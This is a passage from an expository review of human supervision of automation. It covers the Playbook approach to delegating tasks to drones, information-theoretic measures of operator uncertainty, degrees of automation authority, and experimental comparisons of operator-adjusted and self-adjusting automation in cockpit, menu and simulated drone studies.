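### A worked example

An invented example shows how much each instruction can settle. Suppose that an operator calls "Overfly target", and that the planner can choose among 4 aircraft, 8 routes, 4 altitudes and 2 sensors. If every combination is possible, there are 4 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 256 plans. The operator doesn't know how the planner chooses, so all of them are equally likely as far as she can tell. Her uncertainty is log₂ 256 = 8 bits, using the measure from the formal version of the tradeoff. It falls as she adds detail:

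| What the operator specifies | Plans left | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the play | 256 | 8 bits |
| Aircraft | 64 | 6 bits |
| Aircraft and route | 8 | 3 bits |
| Aircraft, route and altitude | 2 | 1 bit |
| Aircraft, route, altitude and sensor | 1 | 0 bits |

Naming the route removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the plan, compared with 1 bit for naming the sensor, although each may take a single click. An operator with time for one instruction would learn most about the plan by naming the route. She might still name the sensor if the people waiting for the picture need an infrared image.

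One instruction can also settle several choices. Suppose that only one of the four aircraft has enough fuel for the longest route. There are now 232 possible plans, or about 7.9 bits. Naming the longest route also settles the aircraft and leaves 8 plans, or 3 bits, so one instruction removes nearly 5 bits. This works only if the operator knows about the fuel. Otherwise, the planner will still send the right aircraft, but she won't know in advance which one.

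She can also become less uncertain by learning the planner's habits, without giving any instruction. In the original example, suppose she has learned that the planner always picks the highest of the four altitudes. Only 64 plans are then possible, so she starts with 6 bits of uncertainty instead of 8. Ordering the drone to fly at the highest altitude would not reduce her uncertainty further, though the same order would remove 2 bits for a new operator. Experienced operators can therefore use less detail than beginners and foresee just as much, as long as the planner's habits stay the same.

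These figures measure only how well the operator can foresee the plan, but detail can also affect competency. Suppose an enemy missile battery covers four of the eight routes, and the operator knows about it but the planner has no record of it. Without further instructions, the planner will send the drone past the battery half the time. If she rules out those four routes, 128 plans remain and her uncertainty falls by 1 bit, to 7. This one short instruction makes the system more predictable, and also more competent because the drone now always avoids the battery.

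But suppose the battery has moved without her knowing and now covers the other four routes. Her prohibition still removes exactly 1 bit, but the drone will fly past the battery every time.

A stipulation can do similar harm when the planner has better information than the operator. For instance, the operator may insist on her usual route when the planner's latest weather report shows a storm there. She then knows exactly where the drone will go, but it will fly into the storm. A planner like Miller's would report that a route was impossible, but it would have to accept one that was merely worse than the alternatives.

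Even a good stipulation can add to the operator's workload later. If she has specified a particular aircraft and it develops a fault, the planner can't send another one. It has to report the problem to her, and she has to deal with it, perhaps at a busy moment. She therefore does best to stipulate only what she has better information about than the planner does.

### Approval and other degrees of authority

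The operator can also learn what the drone will do by reading its plan before takeoff. In the example, she could call the play without specifying any detail, then read and approve the plan that comes back. This would reduce her uncertainty about which plan the drone will follow from 8 bits to 0.

In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller notes that reviewing or negotiating a plan takes a supervisor even longer than giving a detailed order, but it gives her a better understanding of what the subordinate will do and may improve the result.

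Reviewing takes especially long if she often rejects what she sees. Suppose she will accept only one of the four aircraft, and the planner picks a new plan at random each time she refuses. She will read four plans on average to get one with the right aircraft. Naming the aircraft at the start would probably be quicker.

Experiments show that checking automation's work can cancel out the time it saves. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of US Air Force studies with simulated drones. In one, participants took longer to finish a routing task when it was highly automated, because they spent time checking the software's answers, which were sometimes wrong. In a later study, people using the more automated version seemed to become complacent, and missed a routing error that came after a series of correct routes. Requiring an operator's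 approval therefore makes a drone predictable to the operator only if they read the plans.

Approval is one of seven degrees of authority that Miller distinguishes:

| Authority | What the automation may do | When the operator learns of its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act | Possibly never |
| Inform | Decide and act, but it must report | Usually afterwards |
| Override | Decide and act unless she steps in | As it acts, or shortly before |
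| Approval | Make a plan, and act once she agrees | Before it acts |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, while she decides what to do and who does it | Before anyone acts |
| Monitor | Comment on her plans and actions | She makes the choices herself |
| None | Nothing | She makes the choices herself |

A report sent after the automation acts does not help the human foresee that action, but she may learn from it how the automation tends to behave. Override authority can include an agreed waiting period before the automation acts. Miller warns that the human may still step in too late, or may destabilise the system by stepping in.

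The operator can give the automation different authority for different parts of a play. Miller's example requires approval for getting an aircraft into the air but gives full authority for the flight to the target. The operator would then review the choice of aircraft but not the route. Sometimes she has no choice because of the system's design or the organisation's rules. For example, she can't approve individual flight-control commands if the system can't display them. And if the rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, she can't authorise the automation to release weapons without approval.

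Mixing levels of automation can make it harder to remember what the software will do by itself. In another study that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants repeatedly assigned new photography tasks to drones and then re-routed the drones. They did both jobs faster when the two had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. A follow-up with a heavier workload also found better performance with similar levels. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to people losing track of which level was active. An operator who gives the software a different level of authority for every subtask might therefore save time on reviews but be surprised more often.

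Miller compares automation along three dimensions: authority, abstraction (the breadth of the task) and aggregation (the resources). Play detail belongs mainly to abstraction. A full description of an act of delegation must specify the task, the resources, and the authority over each. For instance, a unit's software might be free to use the company's own drone but have to ask before using one that belongs to the battalion.

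Limiting the planner's resources can reduce the operator's uncertainty as much as adding detail to a play. If the operator in the worked example restricts the planner to a specific one of the four aircraft, her uncertainty falls by 2 bits, just as if she had named that aircraft in the play. But she can set this limit once, before a busy period, and it will apply to every play she calls afterwards.

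### The backplane

Even a detailed order leaves a great deal unsaid. In his 2014 paper, Miller calls the shared rules, priorities and expectations that a subordinate follows without being told the "backplane". It is why a football captain never has to tell the players not to use guns. Without a backplane, the supervisor would have to anticipate everything that could go wrong, and giving an order would be as much work as writing a computer program.

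Some machines already have a simple backplane. When a controller at an oil refinery or a nuclear power plant gives a command, the control system carries out a complicated series of adjustments, which Miller compares to calling a play. Fail-safe behaviours built into the plant limit those adjustments, so the controller doesn't have to add "and do not overheat anything" to each command.

The same rules can also surprise an operator who has forgotten them or never knew them. For instance, an operator may send a drone behind a mountain without knowing that it returns to a set point when it loses its radio link, and then wonder why it turned around. Miller expects such surprises because a supervisor has to assume some background behaviour to keep her orders short, and she may assume wrongly.

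Miller's partial remedy is for the system to warn the supervisor when an order conflicts with a background rule. For example, if a play would bring a drone down to its minimum fuel, the system should warn the pilot before the play starts. Commanders sometimes knowingly order missions that will destroy a vehicle, so Miller would have the system ask for confirmation. Confirming adds little work if it is needed only in unusual cases, but the remedy works only for conflicts that the software can detect.

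### Granularity of control

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses a related term, "granularity of control", for how specific an operator's inputs to a system have to be. Its scale, taken from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has four levels, from finest to coarsest: manual control; programmable control, in which the operator sets every parameter of a task; Playbook control, in which she picks from ready-made but adaptable behaviours; and goal-based control, in which she needs to supply only a high-level goal.

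This scale puts plays one step below goals, which agrees with Miller's account. A goal allows any method, whereas a play allows only those that fit its template. But granularity describes what a system requires of its operator, while she chooses the play detail each time she calls a play. A Playbook lets her move along much of the scale. Calling "Overfly target" and adding nothing is close to goal-based control, and filling in every waypoint, altitude and sensor setting is close to programmable control.

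Granularity also leaves out authority, which the National Academies treat as part of the level of automation. Two operators could therefore call plays at the same coarse granularity but face very different amounts of uncertainty. One might approve the plan before take-off, while the other lets the drone take off immediately.

### Moving between levels in FLEX-IT

Several levels of control are of little use to an operator who has trouble switching between them. Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013), in *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, set out to give pilots of remote aircraft as much flexibility as a supervisor has with well-trained human staff. Because the automation couldn't understand ordinary speech as human staff do, the designers needed other ways for pilots to redirect or overrule it.

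*Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) describes FLEX-IT, short for "Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies", an interface being developed with the US Air Force. It has four control modes. In the most manual mode, the pilot flies the aircraft with a stick and throttle. In the most automated, she calls a play, and the software plans and carries out a series of tasks. She can change modes during a mission, for example by taking over an aircraft for a difficult manoeuvre and then handing it back.

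Ruff and Calhoun report that nineteen drone operators gave encouraging ratings and comments after seeing storyboards and a demonstration. Pilots and video-game players later tried a version for several aircraft in 90-minute sessions. They also found it promising, but their comments showed it needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

One of the intermediate modes is called the "noodle", after the bendable line that extends from the nose of the aircraft's symbol on the map. In this mode, the pilot uses the stick and throttle to bend the line left, right, up or down, and the aircraft follows the path she has drawn. She decides exactly where it will go in the near future, but she doesn't have to steer it there.

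In a small experiment, people typically drew such a path in less than a minute. Ruff and Calhoun compared this with an estimate of how long the same paths would take to fly, and put the saving in the pilot's attention at about 90 per cent. For example, a pilot who spends one minute drawing a path that takes ten minutes to fly could use the other nine minutes for her other aircraft, less any time she spends checking that this one is still on its path.

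## Is automation better adjusted by the operator or by itself?

The tradeoff implies that operators should have more work when they adjust the automation themselves, and should find it harder to predict when it adjusts itself. Researchers have compared the two arrangements in simulated cockpits, drone missions and process control, and in the menus of ordinary software. Their results on workload conflict, probably because some operators had to make far more adjustments than others. Hardly any researchers measured how well people could predict the automation.

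### Direct comparisons in control tasks

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, gave students several cockpit-like jobs to do at once on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 gallons, and watched four gauges for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. They also had to remember the readings on other displays. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic control.

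In the first experiment, the students' brain activity controlled the switching. Software used scalp electrodes to calculate how engaged a student was, and updated the figure every two seconds. In the second experiment, students pressed the space bar when they wanted help, and each press automated the joystick task for ten seconds. Bailey and colleagues chose ten seconds because automated periods in the first experiment lasted that long on average.

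Half the students in each experiment controlled the switching. Each of the others received the same switches at the same times as one of these students. This design separates the effect of controlling the switching from the effect of the help itself. Forty students took part in each experiment, and the analysis covers 36 of them.

Students who used the space bar to ask for help rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 60.5 for those who received the same help without asking. They also managed the fuel worse, with an average error score of 183 compared with 128. The extra work presumably came from keeping track of their own performance and deciding when to press. The other students found the job easier even though they could not predict when the next switch would come.

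Workload with the brain-triggered system averaged 58.6. Bailey and colleagues found that workload was the only measure that differed significantly between the students who used this system and those who used the space bar. The experiments therefore support the prediction about workload, but show no clear gain in performance from the added workload.

However, delegating with the space bar was laborious. A student who wanted the joystick task automated for a whole 15-minute trial would have had to press it 90 times, whereas a pilot can engage an autopilot once and leave it on. The more often students asked for help, the higher the workload they reported and the less accurately they tracked the circle. Asking may have distracted them, or students who were already struggling may have asked more often.

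Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared the two arrangements in a simulation of several drones. Each participant worked with both. In some trials the software changed how much it helped with analysing images based on how well the participant was doing, and in others participants could change the level themselves at any time. When participants controlled the level, they took slightly longer over the images but did slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that managing the level took some effort, but that delegating kept people more alert.

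Jürgen Sauer's process-control studies found the opposite effect on workload. His operators reported less workload when they controlled the automation, although the system performed better when it adjusted itself. According to Saghafian and colleagues, operators in control also trusted the system more and understood the situation better. Park and colleagues (2018), however, found that self-adjusting automation was better for both performance and workload.

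One reason for Sauer's result may be that his operators rarely adjusted the automation. Saghafian and colleagues report that these operators were conservative about using it and changed its level as seldom as they could. The workload of controlling automation depends on how often the design makes the operator decide. An operator who sets a level once has little to do, while Bailey's students had to renew their request every ten seconds.

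The effects of self-adjusting automation also depend on what triggers it. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety, compared with automation triggered by events or by the operator. Johnson suggests that operators may worry about the machine taking over when they perform poorly. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation were more confident and used more active strategies. Under low stress, no arrangement was clearly better for the main task.

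### Menus that people or software rearrange

In experiments with ordinary software, researchers can time the adjusting. Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, had 27 students select items from three kinds of menu. Each menu had room at the top for four items, so that people could reach them quickly.

In the static menu, the top section always held the four items that a student would need most often. The experimenters could work these out because they knew the sequence of selections in advance. In the adaptive menu, software filled the section with two frequently used items and two recently used ones. In the adaptable menu, the section was empty until the student clicked arrows to move items into it.

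Students made 200 selections with each menu, took a break, and then made the same 200 selections again. They could customize the adaptable menu only during the break. The selections came from records of an administrative assistant's use of Microsoft Word, with the names disguised so that "New" in the "File" menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities.

The second set of selections took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. Five students had not customized their menus properly, or at all. The other 22 averaged 302, 301 and 327 seconds respectively. When they arranged the menu themselves, they were as fast as with the best fixed arrangement and about 8 per cent faster than with the self-adjusting menu.

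Four of the five students who failed to customize properly had used the adaptable menu first. Students who began with one of the other menus had already seen that useful items belonged at the top. Findlater and McGrenere conclude that people may need to see an example before they recognize the value of customizing, even when it takes only a few clicks.

These times leave out the customizing, which took 142 seconds on average. The 22 students who customized their menus saved 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. At that rate, a user would need about 1,100 selections to make up the time spent customizing. Since 200 selections represented about four weeks of the assistant's work, that would take her about five months, or longer if her needs changed and she had to rearrange the menu.

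Users recover the time they spend customizing much sooner if the alternative is a menu that nobody has arranged. Between the first and second set of selections, the same 22 students became 102 seconds faster with the adaptable menu, but only 22 seconds faster with the static one. Practice probably explains a similar amount of the improvement in both cases, so customizing saved about 80 seconds per 200 selections. The assistant would recover her 142 seconds in about seven weeks.

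Most students liked being in control. Fifteen preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and only one said this of the adaptable menu. Six complained that the adaptive menu was inconsistent, even though Findlater and McGrenere had tried to make its rule as predictable as possible. They did not ask the students to predict which items would appear, so the complaints are the only evidence of how unpredictable the menu was.

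### Accuracy against predictability

The three menus differed in control, predictability and how well they suited the task, so we can't tell from the results how much each of these mattered. In the study introduced earlier, Gajos and colleagues varied predictability and accuracy separately. All of their software adjusted itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether the operator or the software should make the adjustments. But it addresses more directly than the other experiments whether competency is worth some unpredictability.

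Twenty-three people had to find and click 60 buttons in each of four rounds, using a modified version of Word. An added toolbar showed eight buttons that changed as people worked, and it included the button they needed either 50 or 70 per cent of the time. In the predictable version, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable version, the buttons changed at random, within limits that kept the accuracy at 50 or 70 per cent. People could always use the ordinary menus and toolbars instead.

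| Outcome | Accuracy raised from 50% to 70% | Random toolbar made predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a round | 197 to 177 seconds | 186 to 188 seconds (not significant) |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 71% to 86% | 79% to 78% (not significant) |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 3.9 to 2.6 | 3.4 to 3.1 (not significant) |
| Feeling of efficiency, out of 7 | 2.9 to 4.3 | 3.3 to 3.9 (not significant) |
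| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 3.8 to 4.7 | 3.7 to 4.7 |
| Knowing when the toolbar would help, out of 7 | 2.6 to 3.4 (not significant) | 2.3 to 3.7 |

Accuracy had a larger effect than predictability on speed, toolbar use, frustration and the feeling of efficiency. Predictability had a larger effect on whether people knew when the toolbar would help, and the two had similar effects on how much in control people felt.

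People also did better with the random toolbar that was right 70 per cent of the time than with the predictable one that was right half the time. They finished a round in 176 seconds instead of 199, and found the random toolbar less frustrating and more useful. Someone choosing between the two would have good reason to accept the less predictable one.

Eye-tracking of some participants suggests that they did use the toolbar's predictability. With the random toolbar, they looked at the toolbar first and failed to find the button 41 per cent of the time, close to the 40 per cent that Gajos and colleagues expected from its average accuracy. With the predictable toolbar, this happened 34 per cent of the time. Participants were apparently learning when the toolbar was not worth checking, but this saved too little time to show up in the results.

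Unpredictability is likely to do more harm in drones than it did in this experiment. When the toolbar shows the wrong button, the user only wastes a glance, because the toolbar cannot press buttons itself, whereas a drone that unexpectedly changes course has already acted by the time the operator notices. Gajos and colleagues also tested only one increase in accuracy. If the random toolbar had been right 55 per cent of the time instead of 70, people might have preferred the predictable one.

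### Adaptive aids without an operator-adjusted rival

Two experiments that favour adaptive automation do not show whether the operator or the system should adjust it, because neither let operators do so. In one, a 1997 study by Brian Hilburn and colleagues, military air traffic controllers had a lower workload when a descent-planning aid came on only in heavy traffic. Controllers who could switch the aid on themselves might also have chosen those periods, but they would have had to do it when they were busiest.

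The other is the reconnaissance experiment with a drone and a ground robot in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). Sixteen people each completed 12 five-minute missions. In manual missions, they identified targets themselves throughout. In static missions, software took over this task halfway through. In adaptive missions, it took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

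After the halfway point, people noticed 22.6 per cent of the changes in the manual condition, 42.9 per cent in the static one and 57.8 per cent in the adaptive one. Their average workload ratings were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100, respectively. Static and adaptive automation did not differ significantly on the questions about the situation.

Parasuraman and colleagues credit the adaptive system's advantage to giving help only to the people who need it. But in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants met the condition for help and received the same aid at the same time as in the static condition. Selective help can hardly account for a difference of 15 percentage points, and the reason for it remains unclear.

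Another comparison raises doubts about how much it matters what triggers a change in automation. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance for one group and elapsed time for another, and found no significant difference in performance between the groups. However, the study had only 24 participants, and the performance-based system changed levels more often, so the trigger was not the only difference between the groups.

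The second comparison comes from Bailey's first experiment. Students whose own brain signals controlled the switching did not perform significantly better or report significantly less workload than students who received someone else's switches. Only students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency about automation seem to have benefited. They remembered the displays better when their own brain signals controlled the switching.

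Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis covers far more evidence, with 35 studies. She estimates that adaptive automation reduces workload by about half a standard deviation and improves task performance by about a third of one. But she counts both operator-adjusted and self-adjusting systems as adaptive, and compares them with fixed automation or manual control. She recorded whether the operator or the system made the adjustments in each study, but gives no separate averages for the two kinds. Her estimates therefore support changing the level of automation during use, but don't show which of the two should change it.

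Across studies, Johnson finds that systems that responded to the operator's state had the largest benefits, and those that responded to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent ones. The result of a comparison between "adaptive" and "adaptable" automation can therefore depend on which trigger the researchers choose for the adaptive system.

### Do operators know when they need help?

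Critics of operator-adjusted automation argue that people judge their own workload badly. Noticing overload takes attention, so an operator may not realize that she needs help until it is too late. She may also be too busy to work out which level of automation would suit her.

*Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals* (Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2018) found that people often fail to choose the level of automation that would help them most. Participants had to pick out short lines on a screen and short tones in earphones from slightly longer ones, with help from a machine that was right 90 per cent of the time. Thirty-six people could choose among four levels, ranging from doing everything themselves to letting the machine answer unless they vetoed it. In a second experiment, 32 other people had to stay at a fixed level, and their detection was generally better.

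The researchers measured detection with d′, a score that is zero for guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling targets from non-targets. A machine that classifies 90 per cent of both correctly has a d′ of about 2.6. People who chose their own level of automation averaged about 1.1 for the lines and 2.2 for the tones. They could have done better, especially with the lines, by choosing the most automated level and never using the veto.

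These averages include answers that people gave before seeing the machine's suggestion. But when people had to detect lines and tones together, they still scored only 1.25 on the lines after using the machine's help. Even the participants who had to stay at the most automated level averaged 2.27, slightly below what the machine could have scored alone, so their vetoes did more harm than good. People misjudged both the machine's individual answers and how much of the task to give it.

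Thropp and colleagues suggest several reasons why people did worse when they could choose. Switching levels may have distracted them, they may not have recognized that they needed more help, or they may have preferred a less effective way of working. Reported workload was similar in the two experiments, so the results don't support the idea that having a choice is itself tiring. However, the two experiments used different people, and neither included automation that adjusted itself.

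People can also misjudge how well an arrangement works for them. Sixteen of Findlater and McGrenere's 27 students thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was no faster than the static one and was slower for those who used it first. This is also a problem for the workload studies, because Bailey and Sauer relied on people's own ratings. If operators cannot judge their workload well enough to adjust automation, researchers should be cautious about using their ratings to decide which arrangement is less work.

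Defenders of operator control reply that operators know things that sensors do not detect. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* points out that automation triggered by events can respond only to events its designers anticipated, and ignores how well the operator is coping. Sensors that track the operator can fill part of that gap, but they detect strain only once it has begun. A pilot who hears that her runway may change can hand some work to the automation before she becomes busy.

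The menu experiment gives some support to this reply. Findlater and McGrenere told students in advance that they would make the same selections twice, so those who customized the adaptable menu knew what they would need next. The adaptive software could only follow past use. But in Bailey's experiment, the students had little useful information beyond their own sense of how they were doing, and the brain-triggered system achieved similar performance with less reported workload. Control seems most worthwhile when the operator has information about the task ahead that the software lacks.

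Ruff and Calhoun describe an Air Force experiment on an aid for switching between the cameras of two drones. The aid made the view appear to fly out from the first camera to a high point above the second drone, then down to that drone's camera. In one version, the software held the high view for two seconds. In another, the operator could look around from there and decide when to fly in. The results favoured letting the operator control this stage, perhaps because she knew when she had found her bearings. They caution that a longer automatic pause might have worked just as well.

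People seem to know roughly when they need more help from automation, but they often ask for too little. Thropp's participants used the most automated level 41 per cent of the time when they had to detect both lines and tones, compared with 30 per cent when they had only one of these tasks. In a questionnaire beforehand, students who had more trouble controlling their attention wanted more help from a computer. Saghafian and colleagues also report that operators turn to automation more often as workload rises.

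Self-adjusting systems can also give the wrong amount of help. In one of the Air Force experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people did better work on images with a performance-based system than with a fixed level of automation. But the system raised the level more often than it lowered it, so people tended to stay at high levels, where they were more likely to become complacent. The researchers then made it easier for the system to return work to the operator. In the next experiment, people spent more time at lower levels and still worked faster and more accurately than with fixed automation.

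### The missing measure of unpredictability

No study in the table below measured competency, workload and unpredictability while comparing operator-adjusted with self-adjusting automation.

| Study | Comparison | Competency | Workload | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Operator-adjusted and self-adjusting | No significant difference | Higher when operators adjusted | No measure |
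| Kidwell and colleagues | Operator-adjusted and self-adjusting | Mixed, with slight differences | Slower image analysis suggests a small cost | No measure reported |
| Sauer and colleagues | Operator-adjusted and self-adjusting | Better when self-adjusting | Lower when operators adjusted | No measure reported |
| Findlater and McGrenere | Operator-adjusted, self-adjusting and fixed | Operator-adjusted faster than self-adjusting, except when used first | 142 seconds of customizing, but no workload rating | Complaints about inconsistency |
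| Thropp and colleagues | Operator-adjusted and fixed | Better when fixed | Similar | No measure |
| Gajos and colleagues | Four self-adjusting versions | Faster with higher accuracy | Ratings of frustration and efficiency only | Ratings of predictability |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Self-adjusting, fixed and manual | Best when self-adjusting | Lowest when self-adjusting | No measure |
| Hilburn and colleagues | Self-adjusting and fixed | No result reported | Lower with help only in heavy traffic | No measure |

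Part of the second prediction hardly needs an experiment, because a student who presses the space bar knows that the automation is about to come on, while one whose brain signals control it usually does not. We don't know how much this uncertainty matters. In Bailey's second experiment, the students who could not control the switches managed the fuel better than those who could, so any surprise did not outweigh the relief of not having to decide. But each automatic spell lasted only ten seconds and affected one simple task. An unexpected switch between pilot and autopilot could do far more harm.

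## What did experiments with uncrewed vehicles find about plays?

In experiments with simulated robots and drones, people who could call plays usually did at least as well as people who had to steer every vehicle, and often did better or worked faster. Their reported workload changed little. The effects of plays on people in situations the plays don't suit are less clear, and researchers have seldom measured how well operators can predict what a play will do.

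### Capture the flag with simulated robots

In RoboFlag, Parasuraman and colleagues had people direct up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints or both. In the first of their three experiments, people could not know whether the opponent would attack or defend. People with the delegation interface succeeded in more missions and finished them sooner. In the second experiment, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and waypoints. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how broad a task a person could delegate and whether a play could go to several robots at once. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but not with eight.

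People in the second experiment rated their workload slightly higher when they had both kinds of control. A computer model of the operator's tasks, run many times with random variation, produced similar differences in workload between interfaces. These results fit the tradeoff, because people performed better but had to work slightly harder. Someone who has both plays and waypoints must keep deciding which to use, and may not have time to decide well when controlling eight robots. But the experiments compared only performance and workload. The unpredictability in the first experiment came from the opponent's behaviour, not from the operator's own robots.

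Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, considered RoboFlag only a partial validation of delegation because the game is relatively simple (*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, 2007). They noted that many interfaces seemed beneficial at first but turned out to have problems that better testing would have found. For delegation, they worried about extra or uneven workload and the time operators need to switch between tasks.

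They planned a more realistic test, in which one operator would direct two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter through a city to make a route safe for a convoy. The team would have to find a mined car, clear it and fight off any enemies nearby. The operator would start from a mission template, fill in some details and leave others to the automation. Obstacles, lost radio contact and mechanical failures would then force the team to change the plan. If the robots could not handle these problems, the operator would take over, for example by moving the robot that provides covering fire closer to the enemy.

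This scenario would be a harder test of plays than RoboFlag because a template chosen at the start might no longer suit the mission a few minutes later. Freedy and colleagues also warned that unpredictability could outweigh the benefits of automation if the system changed its behaviour without the operator's knowledge or approval. However, they proposed to study control of the robots, team performance and mission effectiveness, but not whether the operator could predict the robots' behaviour.

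### Drones shared between two operators

Later experiments used simulated drones. Lisa Fern and Robert Shively compared several levels of automation in 2009, and Shaw and colleagues studied the benefits and costs of delegation in 2010. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018) summarises both as finding that plays helped with mission tasks and workload, compared with manual control or with automation for a single drone. A play has an advantage over single-drone automation because one command can set several drones to work.

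In their own experiment, Fern and colleagues gave pairs of people three or five drones to share. One partner watched the entrance of a building downtown, and the other watched a suburban road. Either could ask the other to hand over a drone. Their most important job was to attack any military vehicle that suddenly acquired a gun, and they had to confirm the target with a second drone's camera before firing. Their other jobs, in order of priority, were to follow other military vehicles with a camera, mark civilian vehicles as friendly and answer chat messages.

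Each pair worked in three modes. In manual mode, they set waypoints on a map and pointed each camera by hand. The second mode added "tools" for managing the cameras, such as a button that pointed several cameras at the same spot. In the third mode, they had plays for watching a place, patrolling a road and preparing an attack. The attack play aimed the cameras at the target and readied a laser and a weapon, but the participant still had to fire. Everyone flew four eight-minute missions in each mode.

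| Outcome | Manual | Tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly attacked | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack downtown | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles correctly marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28 seconds | 32 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Overall score | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays produced the highest overall score, but the difference from manual control was not statistically significant. The clearest gains over manual control were in marking civilian vehicles and in the speed of downtown attacks, which took about half as long with plays. On the suburban road, attacks took about as long in all three modes. The overall score did not count time, so it probably understates the benefit of plays in a mission where half a minute matters.

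It is doubtful that delegation itself made the downtown attacks faster. Tall buildings and other traffic made it hard to find the target again with a second drone, and both the plays and the tools helped by sharing the target's location between cameras. People using the tools were as fast as people using plays, even though they still did the steering themselves. A manual interface with a button for sharing the location might have saved the same half-minute.

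Extra functions can also make a system less competent. People who had the tools correctly attacked only about a third of the armed vehicles, far fewer than people with no help. Fern and colleagues think participants had trouble working out when each tool would be useful, whereas each play was obviously connected to one of their jobs. On average, participants rated the tools and the plays equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, but many thought the tools had made their attacks worse.

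The sample limits how far these results apply. The participants were twelve men aged 19 to 25 who played video games for at least ten hours a week, and none had flown a drone or served in the military. The partners were friends or co-workers, which may have made sharing easier. The statistical analysis treated the twelve men as independent, but one partner's results depended partly on which drones the other was willing to give up. The experiment therefore provides less evidence than twelve people working alone would have.

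### Did plays reduce workload?

Participants in Fern's experiment rated their workload at about 50 out of 100 on average in all three modes. Plays may still have saved effort, because people can use the effort they save on one job to do more of another, and then feel just as busy. Fern and colleagues therefore treat marking civilians, which had a lower priority than dealing with military vehicles, as a measure of spare capacity. When using plays, people marked more civilians and answered chat messages faster.

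Chat had the lowest priority, so it should have benefited most from any spare attention. People with plays replied faster than people in manual mode, but they answered a smaller share of the messages. The difference was less than one message per mission. The average reply time leaves out unanswered messages, so people with plays could have seemed faster because they replied only when they noticed a message at once.

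Fern and colleagues suggest that both plays and tools drew people's attention to the camera pictures and away from the rest of the screen. In manual mode, people had to keep looking at the map to steer the drones, so they may have been more likely to notice a new message in the chat window below it. Fern and colleagues add that this narrowing of attention might fade with practice. Until it does, a play could save an operator effort but leave her less aware of unrelated messages.

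Automating one job can also improve people's performance on another. In the Air Force study of assigning photography tasks and re-routing drones, Ruff and Calhoun report that people analysed images better when the software did more of the assigning and re-routing, most likely because they had more time for the images. A questionnaire about overall effort could easily miss this kind of benefit.

Fern's experiment also tested whether people could handle more drones. Pairs with five drones scored 62 per cent overall, compared with 55 per cent for pairs with three, and did not report significantly more workload. The extra drones made the most difference downtown, where the share of civilian vehicles correctly marked rose from 47 to 60 per cent, compared with a rise from 62 to 70 per cent on the road. The effect of plays on the overall score did not depend significantly on the number of drones.

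In RoboFlag, by contrast, the benefit of a flexible interface disappeared when the number of robots rose from four to eight. The two results are compatible, because two people sharing five drones have only two and a half each. Calling a play takes little time, but someone still has to look at what the drones find. Earlier studies that Fern and colleagues cite found that a single operator has difficulty following the pictures from three or more drones and leaves some underused.

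### When no play fits

Designers write plays in advance, so a playbook covers only the situations they thought of. Miller's group ran three experiments, funded by the US Army's Aeroflightdynamics Directorate, on what they called "non-optimal play environments". In these situations, the operator needs the vehicles to do something that has no play or that the available plays suit poorly.

An operator will usually notice that a play is missing, because she looks for it and cannot find it. A play that doesn't suit the task is harder to recognise. Suppose she uses the road-patrol play to watch a truck that has stopped under a bridge. The drones fly up and down the road as they should, and her screen shows no fault, but no drone stays where it can see the truck. She has to realise that a play can run correctly and still not do what she needs.

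Miller's group wanted to know whether plays that usually work well might leave people worse prepared for such situations. They considered complacency, expectation, loss of training and automation bias as possible causes. A complacent operator stops checking a play because it has worked every time. Expectation leads an operator to assume that the drones will do what they did last time, even though the situation has changed. Loss of training means that an operator has called plays for so long that she is slow to steer by hand. An operator with automation bias keeps following the software's solution when other evidence suggests that it is wrong.

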